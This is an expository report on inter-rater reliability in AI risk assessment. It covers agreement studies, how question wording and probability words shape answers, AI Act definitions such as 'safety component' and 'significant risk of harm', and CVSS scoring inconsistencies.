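The assessors agreed most when the evidence was a specific kind of file. In both projects, they gave identical scores for version pinning, which means fixing the exact versions of the software that a project depends on. These versions are recorded in standard configuration files. The assessors disagreed in both projects about vulnerability scanning, scoring KServe 0 and 2 and vLLM 2 and 1. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements clustered where a project's documentation described a practice but there was no dedicated file to prove it. For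 example, a project may say that it scans its code without having set up an automatic scan that blocks unsafe changes.

Raters agreed somewhat more when sorting legal text. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems by whether each was mainly about documentation, an organisational process or a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69 overall, 0.73 for documentation, 0.66 for processes and 0.61 for AI risk.

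New raters would probably agree less. The four raters had repeatedly practised on 21 of the requirements, discussed their differences and revised the instructions until kappa reached 0.61 for every category. Those 21 requirements were then included in the 87. All four raters also had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group does not make the classifications correct.

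Even a form about what a document contains can require judgement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored how fully developers and outside evaluators report on matters such as bias, privacy and carbon emissions. A report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. Because people can disagree about what is enough, Reuel and colleagues had annotators score 390 items twice, independently, and a lead author settled the disagreements. They also checked whether their conclusions held after allowing for differences between annotators. Their main finding, an average of 0.77 for developers' own reports against 2.64 for outside evaluations, is too large for a slightly strict annotator to have produced, but one could more easily have affected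 the small differences between types of developer.

### Do raters agree more about facts than about harm?

If raters agreed about documented facts and disagreed only about harm, designers could make forms more reliable by asking only factual questions. Comparing one study with another cannot show whether they do, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Comparisons within a study are more useful because the raters stay the same.

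Schnitzer and colleagues' results fit the explanation, with agreement highest for documentation and lowest for AI risk. But with only 87 requirements, a gap of 0.12 between two kappas could be chance. The kappas for individual pairs of raters also overlap, with one pair at 0.58 for documentation and another at 0.77 for AI risk. The two security assessors' scores fit the explanation too, as they agreed about version pinning and disagreed about practices that existed only in prose. However, Huang and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards, in a set of 30 scores.

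The psychiatrists' ratings suggest the opposite. Whether a reply says that it comes from an AI is a plain fact that anyone can check by reading the reply. Yet the item on limits had the lowest agreement of all eight, below both harm items. Raters A and C could have agreed completely about what each reply said and still scored it differently, because they had different ideas of what the item required.

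The threat scores also fit the explanation poorly. Aviv and colleagues' raters judged attacks on a system that had no complete public deployment, and they had to answer some vague questions, such as how opaque an agent is. The raters still mostly arrived at the same band, although the calculation may have hidden disagreement on the vaguer questions.

A better explanation may be that raters agree when the form specifies which answer to give for which evidence. For version pinning, the assessors had a list of files to look for. The AIVSS raters also had some rules of this kind, such as counting an agent's unpredictability only if a decision by its language model helped the attack succeed. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions, but these evidently allowed two standards on disclaimers. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies compared two versions of a form on the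 same cases with similar raters. Schnitzer and colleagues came closest when they revised their instructions, but their raters had also discussed the cases in between, so either the revision or the discussion could have raised agreement.

### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Raters and cases | Answer compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists, 360 chatbot replies | Score of 1 to 5 on each of eight items | ICC 0.09 to 0.30; Krippendorff's alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |
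| Aviv and colleagues | 8 experts, 25 threats (15 each) | Severity band calculated from 21 answers | 92.5% match with first rater; Krippendorff's alpha 0.80; AC2 0.98 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 assessors, 15 controls in each of 2 projects | Score of 0 to 3 | 60% exact; kappa 0.41 to 0.73, depending on weights |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | 4 AI engineers and researchers, 87 legal requirements | One of three categories | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 |

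The last column can't be used to rank these forms, because its figures measure agreement in different ways. The 92.5% and the 60% are both percentages of exact matches, but the first is for bands, which can hide small differences, and the second is for the assessors' own answers. The psychiatrists' ICC of 0.19 for harm and the assessors' unweighted kappa of 0.41 for security controls can't be compared directly either, because an ICC gives credit for near misses and an unweighted kappa gives none.

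The two most comparable figures are the quadratically weighted kappa of 0.73 for security controls and the quadratically weighted alpha of 0.80 for threats, because both correct for chance and treat near misses in the same way. But the interval around the 0.80 runs from 0.52 to 0.98, which includes 0.73, so it is unclear even from these figures which raters agreed more.

The psychiatrists' highest alpha was 0.21, with an interval that ends at 0.27, well below 0.52. The difference from the threat scores is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of cases, but its cause is harder to identify. The AIVSS raters had narrower questions, a formula that absorbed small differences and a set of threats chosen to cover several bands. Any of these could have raised alpha, and so could the subject itself.

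The small number of raters is a further problem. The psychiatrists' ICC for all items together was 0.27, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.29. The interval is narrow because there were 360 replies, but there were only three psychiatrists. Replacing Rater C with someone who accepted implicit disclaimers could have changed the result for that item considerably.

Article 6 of the AI Act requires a provider to decide whether a particular system is high-risk, and none of the raters in the table did this. The two legally trained researchers who classified the systems for Lima and colleagues' survey came closest. They began with 158 candidate applications and dropped any whose risk level they could not clearly determine, so the final 48 leave out the cases on which raters would be most likely to disagree. They also classified systems by the Act's lists of uses, without applying the exemption for narrow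 procedural tasks. The vendor of the applicant-ranking tool would have to decide whether that exemption applies.

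## Case descriptions and question wording

### Facts missing from the description

A rater who has only a product description may be unable to classify the product. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), tried to sort 628 German AI startups into the AI Act's risk categories. It reached no conclusion about 69 of them (11%), even after people had checked the unclear cases.

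The Institute, a non-profit, relied on what the startups had published. An OpenAI model searched the web and compiled 2,451 uses of AI. It was told to record eight details of each, such as its purpose, the data it used and whether safety depended on it. Five language models chose a provisional category by majority vote, and two experienced reviewers then checked it. Each startup received the highest category of any of its products. The reviewers left a startup unclassified when a fact was missing or the law was unsettled, but the Institute doesn't give separate numbers for the two causes.

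One fact can change the category. The first three systems below are among those the reviewers could not classify, and the fourth is a more general example from the same study.

| System | Deciding fact | If not | If so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery analytics platform | It performs a safety function | Probably low risk | Possibly high risk |
| Agent that scans the news | It generates text as well as finding articles | Probably low risk | Transparency duties |
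| Motion tracking from video | It can identify particular people | Possibly low risk | Possibly high risk |
| Shift planner | It uses employees' personal characteristics | Possibly low risk | Possibly high risk |

The battery platform is meant to improve the safety, performance and lifespan of lithium-ion batteries. If it only estimates when a battery will wear out, it is probably low risk. If it also detects overheating and cuts the current in a battery that supports the power grid, it may be a safety component of critical infrastructure, which would make it high-risk. The description fits both versions, so two raters could choose different categories just because they guessed differently about what the platform does.

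The missing facts also affect the totals. The Institute left out the 69 startups and reported that 25% of the rest were high-risk. With them included, the share could be anywhere from 23% to 34%.

The two reviewers checked the categories independently, but the Institute does not report how often they agreed, and they had already seen the language models' answers. They changed the category of 58 of the 559 startups they could classify, lowering 49 from high risk to low risk and raising none to high risk. The 89.6% accuracy that the Institute reports for its tool is therefore only the share of the tool's answers that the reviewers did not change.

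An earlier study by the related appliedAI Initiative, *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), had far more unclear cases. It applied a draft of the AI Act to 106 systems used in companies and classed 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%. The main cause of the unclear cases was undefined legal terms, such as "safety component", though some descriptions also lacked detail. Human resources had the largest share of high-risk systems, with nine out of ten, including one that analysed one-minute videos from job applicants.

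The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in 2023 to 11% in 2026, but the two studies covered different systems under different versions of the law, and the later reviewers settled disagreements by choosing the "most reasonable" category. The drop therefore does not prove that the law has become easier to apply.

A description can also contain too much. One of the 2023 study's supposedly clear cases begins with a financial company that recognises callers by their voices, then moves on to improving the search function of Magento, an online shopping platform. The part headed "AI system" describes only the search function, so a rater who relied on that part would have rated the search function. The appliedAI Initiative, however, classed the system as high-risk because it identifies people by voice.

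### How people answer a question

Even with a complete description, raters may answer the same question differently. Survey researchers commonly divide answering into four stages, which the psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out in 1984. A person understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and fits it to one of the available answers. In a 2018 review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau finds the model still useful but thinks it needs supplements because it includes little about motivation or the social side of answering questions.

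A rater asked "How often do recruiters look beyond the first two pages?" must decide whether glancing at page three counts as looking. The rater then remembers a few vacancies, judges whether they were typical and chooses between "rarely" and "sometimes". Asking about the last ten vacancies would help with recall but would still leave "look" undefined.

People often misunderstand survey questions, even when the words are ordinary. Someone who babysits for several families may not know how to answer when an interviewer asks whether they had more than one job last week. The official US definition counts this as one job, but under strict interviewing rules the interviewer may not say so. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) tested whether explanations would help. Interviewers telephoned 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same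 ten questions about housing and purchases, all of which government agencies had already tested. The first interview followed the strict rules. In the second, interviewers could explain what the questions meant to 109 people, but followed the strict rules again with the other 118.

The people who could get explanations changed their answers more often, and the reasons they gave were closer to the official definitions. Conrad and Schober had no records of which answers were right, so this is indirect evidence that explanations improved accuracy. Their earlier laboratory experiment used invented cases with known answers. People answered accurately with or without explanations when a case fitted the question neatly. When it fitted awkwardly, as with the babysitter, answers were almost 60% more accurate with explanations, though the interviews took more than three times as long.

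The same is probably true of AI risk forms, which is another reason to test them on borderline cases such as the applicant-ranking tool.

The form should display definitions next to the question, at least for terms that earlier raters have misread, because putting a definition behind a button may not be enough. A rater who is sure what "procedural" means has no reason to click. In laboratory studies by Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), people interpreted terms such as "household furniture" differently than the researchers intended. They understood the questions better when they could ask for a definition, and best when interviewers also offered one whenever they suspected a misunderstanding.

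Question wording can also affect judgement. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against activities such as barbecues in public places. Some had to consider forbidding the activity and others allowing it. Those who considered forbidding it assessed the arguments on each side more evenly and moved further from their original opinion. The question a rater has in mind while reading a case file might likewise affect how they weigh the evidence, but these experiments were about opinions, and classifying a product under fixed rules may leave less room for such an effect.

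### "Forbid" and "allow"

The best-known evidence on wording comes from split-ballot experiments, in which researchers randomly divide people into groups and give each group a different version of a question. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, half the participants were asked whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and 54% said yes. The other half were asked whether it should "allow" them, and 75% said no. Opposition was 21 percentage points higher with "allow", although not allowing something and forbidding it sound like the same policy.

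Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, gives results from several such experiments, including these from the United States.

| Subject | Would forbid it | Would not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, published 1941 | 54% | 75% |
| Marriage between black and white people, 1989 | 19% | 32% |
| Speech by an admitted communist, 1989 | 34% | 35% |

In New Zealand, also in 1989, 13% of people agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, but 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. Frankovic, a former director of surveys at CBS News, considers differences this large unusual. The question about a communist's speech shows that the effect can disappear.

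Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute it to indifferent people, who support neither a ban nor permission and so answer "no" to both questions. Their evidence comes from four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of "yes" and "no"*, concludes that people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb. On that account, the wording affects the last step, when people choose an answer, and both questions measure the attitude equally well.

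Either explanation would be a problem for a risk form. Suppose one department's form has the question "Does this system need a full assessment?" and another's has "Can this system go ahead without a full assessment?" An undecided official might answer "no" to both. The first department would then let the system go ahead and the second would send it for assessment, even though the official had been consistent.

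A much larger and more recent experiment suggests that the effect is usually small. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, varied the wording of 16 statements on a website that helped voters in Utrecht choose a party. For example, some users saw a statement that the most polluting cars should be "allowed" in the city centre, while others saw that they should be "banned" from it. The 31,112 users answered on a five-point scale. For the six statements with words like "ban", the average answer was 0.05 points more favourable to the thing in question than with the positive wording, equivalent to one user in twenty moving by one point. For the other ten, which used an explicit "not" or similar, the difference was 0.02.

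Words like "ban" had a larger effect on users with less education and interest in politics, roughly 0.15 points for the lowest group and 0.02 for the highest. Raters who know the rules and the system well may therefore be less sensitive to wording than people who fill in the form once a year, although the Utrecht users were not rating AI.

Holleman and colleagues also say that the effect varied widely between statements, from −0.59 to +0.69 points for 80% of those with words like "ban". This range appears to be a mistake, because it matches the average effect plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations of the statements' average scores, which measure how popular each proposal was. Their model does not estimate how the effect of wording varies between statements. The older experiments, with gaps from 1 to 21 percentage points, are better evidence of such variation.

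### Forecasts by AI researchers

Specialists can also give very different answers to closely related questions. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are largely made up of tasks, so one would expect similar dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

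The forecasts are old, but the 69-year gap between them is large, and the definitions may not be its only cause. The researchers who forecast the automation of occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs. Only those who forecast the automation of tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Another pair of questions in the survey gives a more direct comparison. The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A risk form that gives a vivid example of harm could raise likelihood ratings in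 the same way, even if the system being rated is no more dangerous.

### Practitioners and the AI Act's questions

For *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, who all work at Siemens, turned the AI Act's rules into an online questionnaire. They recruited 78 employees of an unnamed global company to use it to classify AI systems from their own work. Eleven did so in video calls while at least two members of the research team watched. The other 67 worked alone, and the researchers recorded which help buttons they clicked, then surveyed them.

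In the observed sessions, several participants misunderstood the question about prohibited practices and considered how someone might misuse their system, although the category depended on its intended use. For example, one of the eleven systems detects fights in video from trains. A rater who imagined someone using it to track passengers could tick a prohibited practice, even though the system is not intended for tracking. According to Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, this mistake often led to the wrong category. They blame the wording of the Act's article on prohibited practices, which emphasises actions and outcomes. The published version of their question begins "Is your AI system intended to", but they do not say whether participants saw that wording.

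In a follow-up with the observed participants, only a quarter of those who gave an opinion agreed that the wording had made questions difficult. The researchers suggest that their own explanations during the sessions had helped. Participants who misread a question may also not have noticed. Survey answers about difficulty are therefore a poor substitute for watching people use a form.

Of the 67 raters who worked alone, 21 said they had trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question about other EU product laws. To answer it, a rater had to know whether the system, or a product it helped keep safe, needed an outside assessment under any of about 20 laws. Few engineers would know that, so clearer wording would help only a little.

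That question also combined several conditions, as did the one about whether a product counted as an AI system. The AI-system question asked for a single yes-or-no answer on three conditions: the system produced outputs from data, made decisions with some autonomy and did more than follow fixed rules. Survey designers call a question double-barrelled when it covers two or more points but allows only one answer. This one is logically sound, because the correct answer is "yes" only if all three conditions hold. But if two raters answer "no", one may be thinking of autonomy and the other of fixed rules, and only separate questions would reveal that they disagree. The study did not compare combined questions with separate ones, so it can't show how much difference separating them would make.

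Participants used definitions and examples more than any other help. Only 9% clicked for an expert's contact details, although access to an expert got the highest score in the survey. The observed participants answered more confidently when they had a clear idea of their system's purpose and how people would use it. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner therefore recommend asking for the system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight before any legal question. This seems sensible and would also give a second rater the same facts to work from.

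The study cannot show how often raters would agree, because each participant classified a different system. If one engineer chose high risk and another chose low risk, both could have been right. The researchers could have measured agreement by giving all 78 participants the same description of an applicant-ranking tool.

### Agreeing with the statement

More than a hundred studies have found that some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Hill and Roberts show in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* that this tendency can make surveys overstate how many people hold false political beliefs. It cannot explain Rugg's result, because it would have increased opposition to the speeches when the question asked about forbidding them, and Rugg found less opposition with that wording.

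In a risk form, the effect of people's habit of agreeing with statements depends on how a "yes" changes the product's classification. Agreeing that a product is used in recruitment moves it towards the high-risk category, while agreeing that it performs a narrow procedural task can take it out. A vendor also has a financial reason to agree with the second statement. Reversing the statement would only push the answers the other way. It is safer to ask what the product does and offer specific alternatives, such as "sorts by date received" and "sorts by score".

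### Rewriting a question about the applicant-ranking tool

Suppose a form contains this question about the applicant-ranking tool, with "yes" leading to an exemption:

"Is the tool only intended to organise applications, and does it not affect hiring decisions?"

The question is double-barrelled, and the "not" makes a "no" hard to interpret. "Organise" is the vendor's own advertising language. One rater may think the tool affects decisions only if it rejects people, while another may count the order of the list. The question also mixes what the vendor intends with what happens at the warehouse company. A better version would ask for facts first:

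1. Does the tool give applicants a score, a rank or an order of preference? (Yes / No / Don't know)
2. When recruiters follow the vendor's instructions, how does the tool order the applications they see first? (By score / By date received / Another way / Don't know)
3. In the last ten vacancies, how many of the applicants invited to interview were on the first two pages of the list? (Number and total / No records)

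A rater who has read only the brochure can now answer "don't know" to the first question, while the personnel manager answers "yes". These answers show that they disagree because they have different information, and a screenshot from the vendor would resolve this. Once both know that the tool scores and ranks people, the European Commission's published example points to the high-risk category. The third question provides evidence of the tool's influence, though a vendor won't have the figures before its first sale. The figures also wouldn't prove influence, since even if all the interviewed applicants came from the first two pages, they might have been the best candidates.

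The new wording would still need testing, for instance by having raters explain each question in their own words. Unlike the old question, it can also miss some of the ways a tool influences recruiters. For example, a tool might give no scores and list applicants by date, but write summaries that call some of them "outstanding". Raters could agree on all three answers and still miss the tool's influence. The form therefore needs an open question as well, such as "What else does the tool show that could make a recruiter prefer one applicant to another?", though raters will probably agree less on that answer than on the other three.

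## Names and definitions of risk categories

Two raters who have the same facts and read the question the same way can still choose different categories when they have to choose by name. Most forms name categories with everyday words such as "likely", "severe" and "significant". These words suggest an order but don't define where one category ends and the next begins, so each rater decides where to draw the boundary.

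### Words for likelihood and severity

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, whose board had worked on the text, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Nobody had noticed the disagreement because they had all accepted the same wording. A form with a box marked "serious possibility" would have hidden it too, since they would all have ticked that box.

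Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave five terms numerical meanings. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to establish an agreed vocabulary. He also saw that a 30% chance of something important is a lot, but "unlikely", one of the accepted terms for it, sounds far more dismissive than the writer may intend. Risk ratings that use such terms can have the same problem.

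People agree more on the meaning of some likelihood words than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents put it within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. Among the analysts, "likely" met this standard, with 83% of answers close to 70%, and so did "unlikely", with 80% close to 20%. "Serious possibility" did not, with only 49% close to its most common value. Words for size did worse than most words for likelihood, and 34% of respondents rejected "significant", as in "a significant portion", as impossible to measure.

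"Severe" is probably harder still, because severity has no natural unit. Suppose the applicant-ranking tool could keep one person from getting a job, or push 200 people one page down the list. A rater has to decide whether the size of each person's harm or the number of people harmed counts for more, and the word "severe" doesn't specify which. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies barely agreed on severity even though their scale had detailed descriptions.

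*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, whereas European medicine leaflets use it for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The probabilities of many harms from AI systems would fall between those two figures.

Organisations define the same probability words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares definitions of "likely", which means 66% to 100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% to NATO. "Very unlikely" means less than 10% to the IPCC, but 5% to 20% in the US intelligence guidelines that *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested on 924 people. A rater who has learned one scale may therefore apply its boundaries to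 a form that uses another.

### Printing the numbers beside the words

One remedy is to print the numbers on the form. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw the probabilities only in words, and a second could also open a table of the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence.

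Estimates fell outside the IPCC's range for the word 53% of the time when the sentence gave no numbers, and 41% of the time when it did. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers, the same as for "unlikely". With numbers it was 17%, so at least half of these readers gave an estimate above the IPCC's 10% limit, which they could see on the screen.

The wording of the sentences may explain some of this. One read that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a double negative like that is easy to misread. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same probability word, so double negatives are unlikely to be the main cause. Readers may also have given their own opinion of the climate instead of what they thought the authors meant.

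The separate table helped less. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each word could cover. For the four main terms, this range fell entirely within the IPCC's range in 14% of cases with the table and 6% without it. Putting a form's definitions in an annex would probably bring a similarly small benefit.

The same pattern appears outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers beside the words brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning.

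Budescu also proposes moving the boundaries to where people already put them. Boundaries calculated from American answers fitted about 40% of Australian and British interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Part of that gain may come from the new "very likely" and "very unlikely" covering wider ranges, which include more answers. Moving the boundaries is still a sensible default, except on forms whose safeguards have to start at a particular probability. On those forms, a neutral name such as "band B" may be safer than a word that most people associate with a different number.

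These experiments tested how readers interpret someone else's word, whereas a rater picks a word for their own estimate. Numbers may well help raters more than they help readers. The two raters who both expected trouble in about one vacancy out of ten ticked different boxes, "unlikely" and "possible". If the form had printed "10% to 33%" beside "unlikely", both could have found the right box.

The meaning of a 10% probability also depends on what it refers to. If a warehouse operator fills 30 vacancies a year and each has an independent 10% chance of trouble, the chance of trouble at least once in the year is 96%. On the IPCC's scale, the same estimate is "unlikely" per vacancy and "very likely" per year. A number also doesn't clarify a vaguely defined event. Budescu and colleagues cite the IPCC's forecast about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, where readers could disagree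 about what counts as large before they consider the probability.

### "Safety component" in the AI Act

An AI system in a product such as a lift or a toy is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an outside assessment under other EU law. "Safety component" was one of the undefined terms that left many systems unclassified in the appliedAI Initiative's 2023 study. The Act defined the term by the time it became law, but when the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, legislators conceded that the definition lacked "the necessary clarity".

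A component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure can endanger people or property. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the first condition depends on the provider's intention, as shown in manuals, technical documents and advertising. The second covers failures that increase a hazard and excludes purely financial loss, reputational harm and mere inconvenience. For example, software that tunes the flame in a gas appliance has no safety function because it is meant to save energy, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component.

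Raters should find the first test easier because two people with the same manual will usually find the same stated purpose. However, the vendor writes the manual and so has some control over the result. The vendor has less control over the second test, but raters have to imagine what might go wrong and how badly. The Commission wants failure to be more than "a theoretical possibility" but doesn't give a probability.

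Its thermostat example shows how much this leaves to the rater's judgment. The main text says that a thermostat that learns a household's routines is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. But a footnote lists thermostats among the appliances that might endanger people, particularly children and vulnerable users. Raters may therefore classify the same thermostat differently depending on whether they picture a healthy adult or a frail 85-year-old in a cold flat.

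The July amendment, which is newer than the draft, settles part of this in law. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page defines a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, convenience or performance are not safety components unless their failure would endanger "health and safety".

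This wording seems to create a new borderline case. The general definition covers danger to property, but the exception for convenience and performance mentions only health and safety. If a system optimises a boiler's fuel use and its failure could burst the pipes without hurting anyone, one rater could include it under the definition and another could exclude it under the new rule.

### "Significant risk of harm"

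Under the EU AI Act, a system on the Annex III list, which includes recruitment, is exempt from the high-risk category if it does not pose a "significant risk of harm". The Act sets no threshold for "significant", but it gives "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" as one way a system can avoid posing such a risk. "Materially" is also a matter of degree, though the phrase at least directs raters to something observable.

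The Commission's draft narrows the choice. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), on the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that the four conditions for the exemption should be read narrowly, and that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. The law firm Freshfields reads the examples as consistently treating AI as high-risk when it materially influences decisions about people's jobs, services or rights.

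That is clear enough for a tool that scores applicants. It is less clear for one that lists them by date and flags any CV without the forklift licence the job requires. If recruiters would have checked the licence anyway, the flag only saves them time. If they skip flagged CVs, an applicant whose licence the tool failed to recognise loses the chance of an interview. The Act sets no figure for how often that must happen before the influence is "material".

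The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation ended on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. That version will have to take account of the July amendment. It will not end every dispute, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge.

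### What happened when 196 people scored software flaws

Unlike the AI Act, CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, has a published definition for every answer and a set of official worked examples, so it is a good test of how much definitions can improve reliability. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) recruited 196 people who used CVSS and assigned them at random to two groups. Each person scored four flaws from written descriptions. The researchers asked experienced users which items caused arguments and chose common flaws that would test those items, so the results show CVSS at its weaker points.

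| Flaw | Item | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaw, triggered by a malicious file | Attack Vector | About 70% "Network", 30% "Local" |
| Acrobat flaw, triggered by a malformed PDF | Attack Vector | About 60% "Local", 40% "Network" |
| Malicious code that runs when the victim clicks a crafted link | User Interaction | 76% "Required", 24% "None" |
| Malicious code stored in a web page, which runs for every visitor | User Interaction | 58% "Required", 42% "None" |
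| Five flaws, including all of the above | Scope | About 60% "Unchanged", 40% "Changed" |

In the official examples, interaction is "Required" for stored code because the victim has to visit the page. Two in five raters thought otherwise, which suggests that raters would also disagree about the hypothetical email attack on an AI assistant.

Scope, which is about whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, did even worse. The right answer was "Changed" for two of the five flaws and "Unchanged" for the other three, yet the split was about the same each time. The answers therefore revealed almost nothing about the flaw. One participant wrote: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." (CVSS 4.0 has since dropped the item.)

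Ratings can be unreliable even when categories are defined, partly because some people don't read the definitions. In Wunder and colleagues' study of people who use CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities, about 30% had never consulted the official documents. The everyday meaning of a word can also override the official one. CVSS defines "Availability" as whether a service works, but 112 of the 196 participants wrongly included whether its data could be reached. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who used the documents while scoring were more accurate, although all the personal factors measured in the study together explained only about 12% of the variation.

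Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. The headline result is that 68% changed at least one of their two severity ratings, such as "medium" or "high". Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. If every rating had the same 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one, so a few erratic raters can't explain the result.

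Two of the four repeated flaws were weaknesses that arguably don't belong in CVSS, such as a server revealing its software version. Leaving them out barely improves consistency, since 25 of the other 59 ratings also changed.

This differs from what researchers usually find about single words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews in which people interpreted such words consistently over time but differed from each other. A CVSS severity, however, depends on eight answers, and changing one can be enough to change the severity. People who found an item confusing may also have made a new guess each time.

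The participants were unpaid volunteers who worked alone, but most CVSS users have colleagues who review at least some of their scores, so ratings at work may be more consistent. The experts who scored threats to Google's payment protocol agreed with each other much better when they used a form partly built from CVSS, but that form also specified how the system was set up.

### How the list of categories steers the answer

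Even well-defined categories can allow two right answers if they overlap. The IPCC defines "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%, so two raters who both estimate 95% can correctly tick different boxes. Budescu recommends categories that cover the whole scale without overlapping. Kent's chart left a gap between 12% and 20%. The AI Act's levels also overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can have both the duties of a high-risk system and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A form that lets the rater tick only one level would leave out one set of duties.

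The number of named categories also affects people's estimates. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of everything that could stop a car from starting. It had six branches for named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, and gave about 8 to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's estimates, this group should have given "all other problems" about 47, but they gave it 14. Car mechanics also failed to make up for missing branches.

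The same researchers found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches instead of one. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggested in 2005 that this happens because people start by dividing the probability equally among the listed possibilities and then adjust too little. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject were less affected, but even experts in decision analysis showed the effect.

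Splitting a risk category into subcategories could raise the total probability a rater gives it, even if the rater's beliefs stay the same. As an invented example, suppose a rater believes there is a 10% chance that the main result of using the ranking tool will be discrimination. The form lists three outcomes: discrimination, another harm and no harm. If the rater's answer gives 30% weight to an equal division among the listed outcomes and 70% to real belief, discrimination gets 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 17%. If the form instead splits discrimination into sex, age, disability and ethnicity, it lists six outcomes, and the four types of discrimination together get 0.3 × 4/6 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 27%.

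Fox and Clemen studied how people spread probabilities over a list, so their findings are less certain to apply to a rater who ticks a single risk category. A designer who splits "high" into "high" and "very high" should at least check whether more systems are then rated "high" or above.

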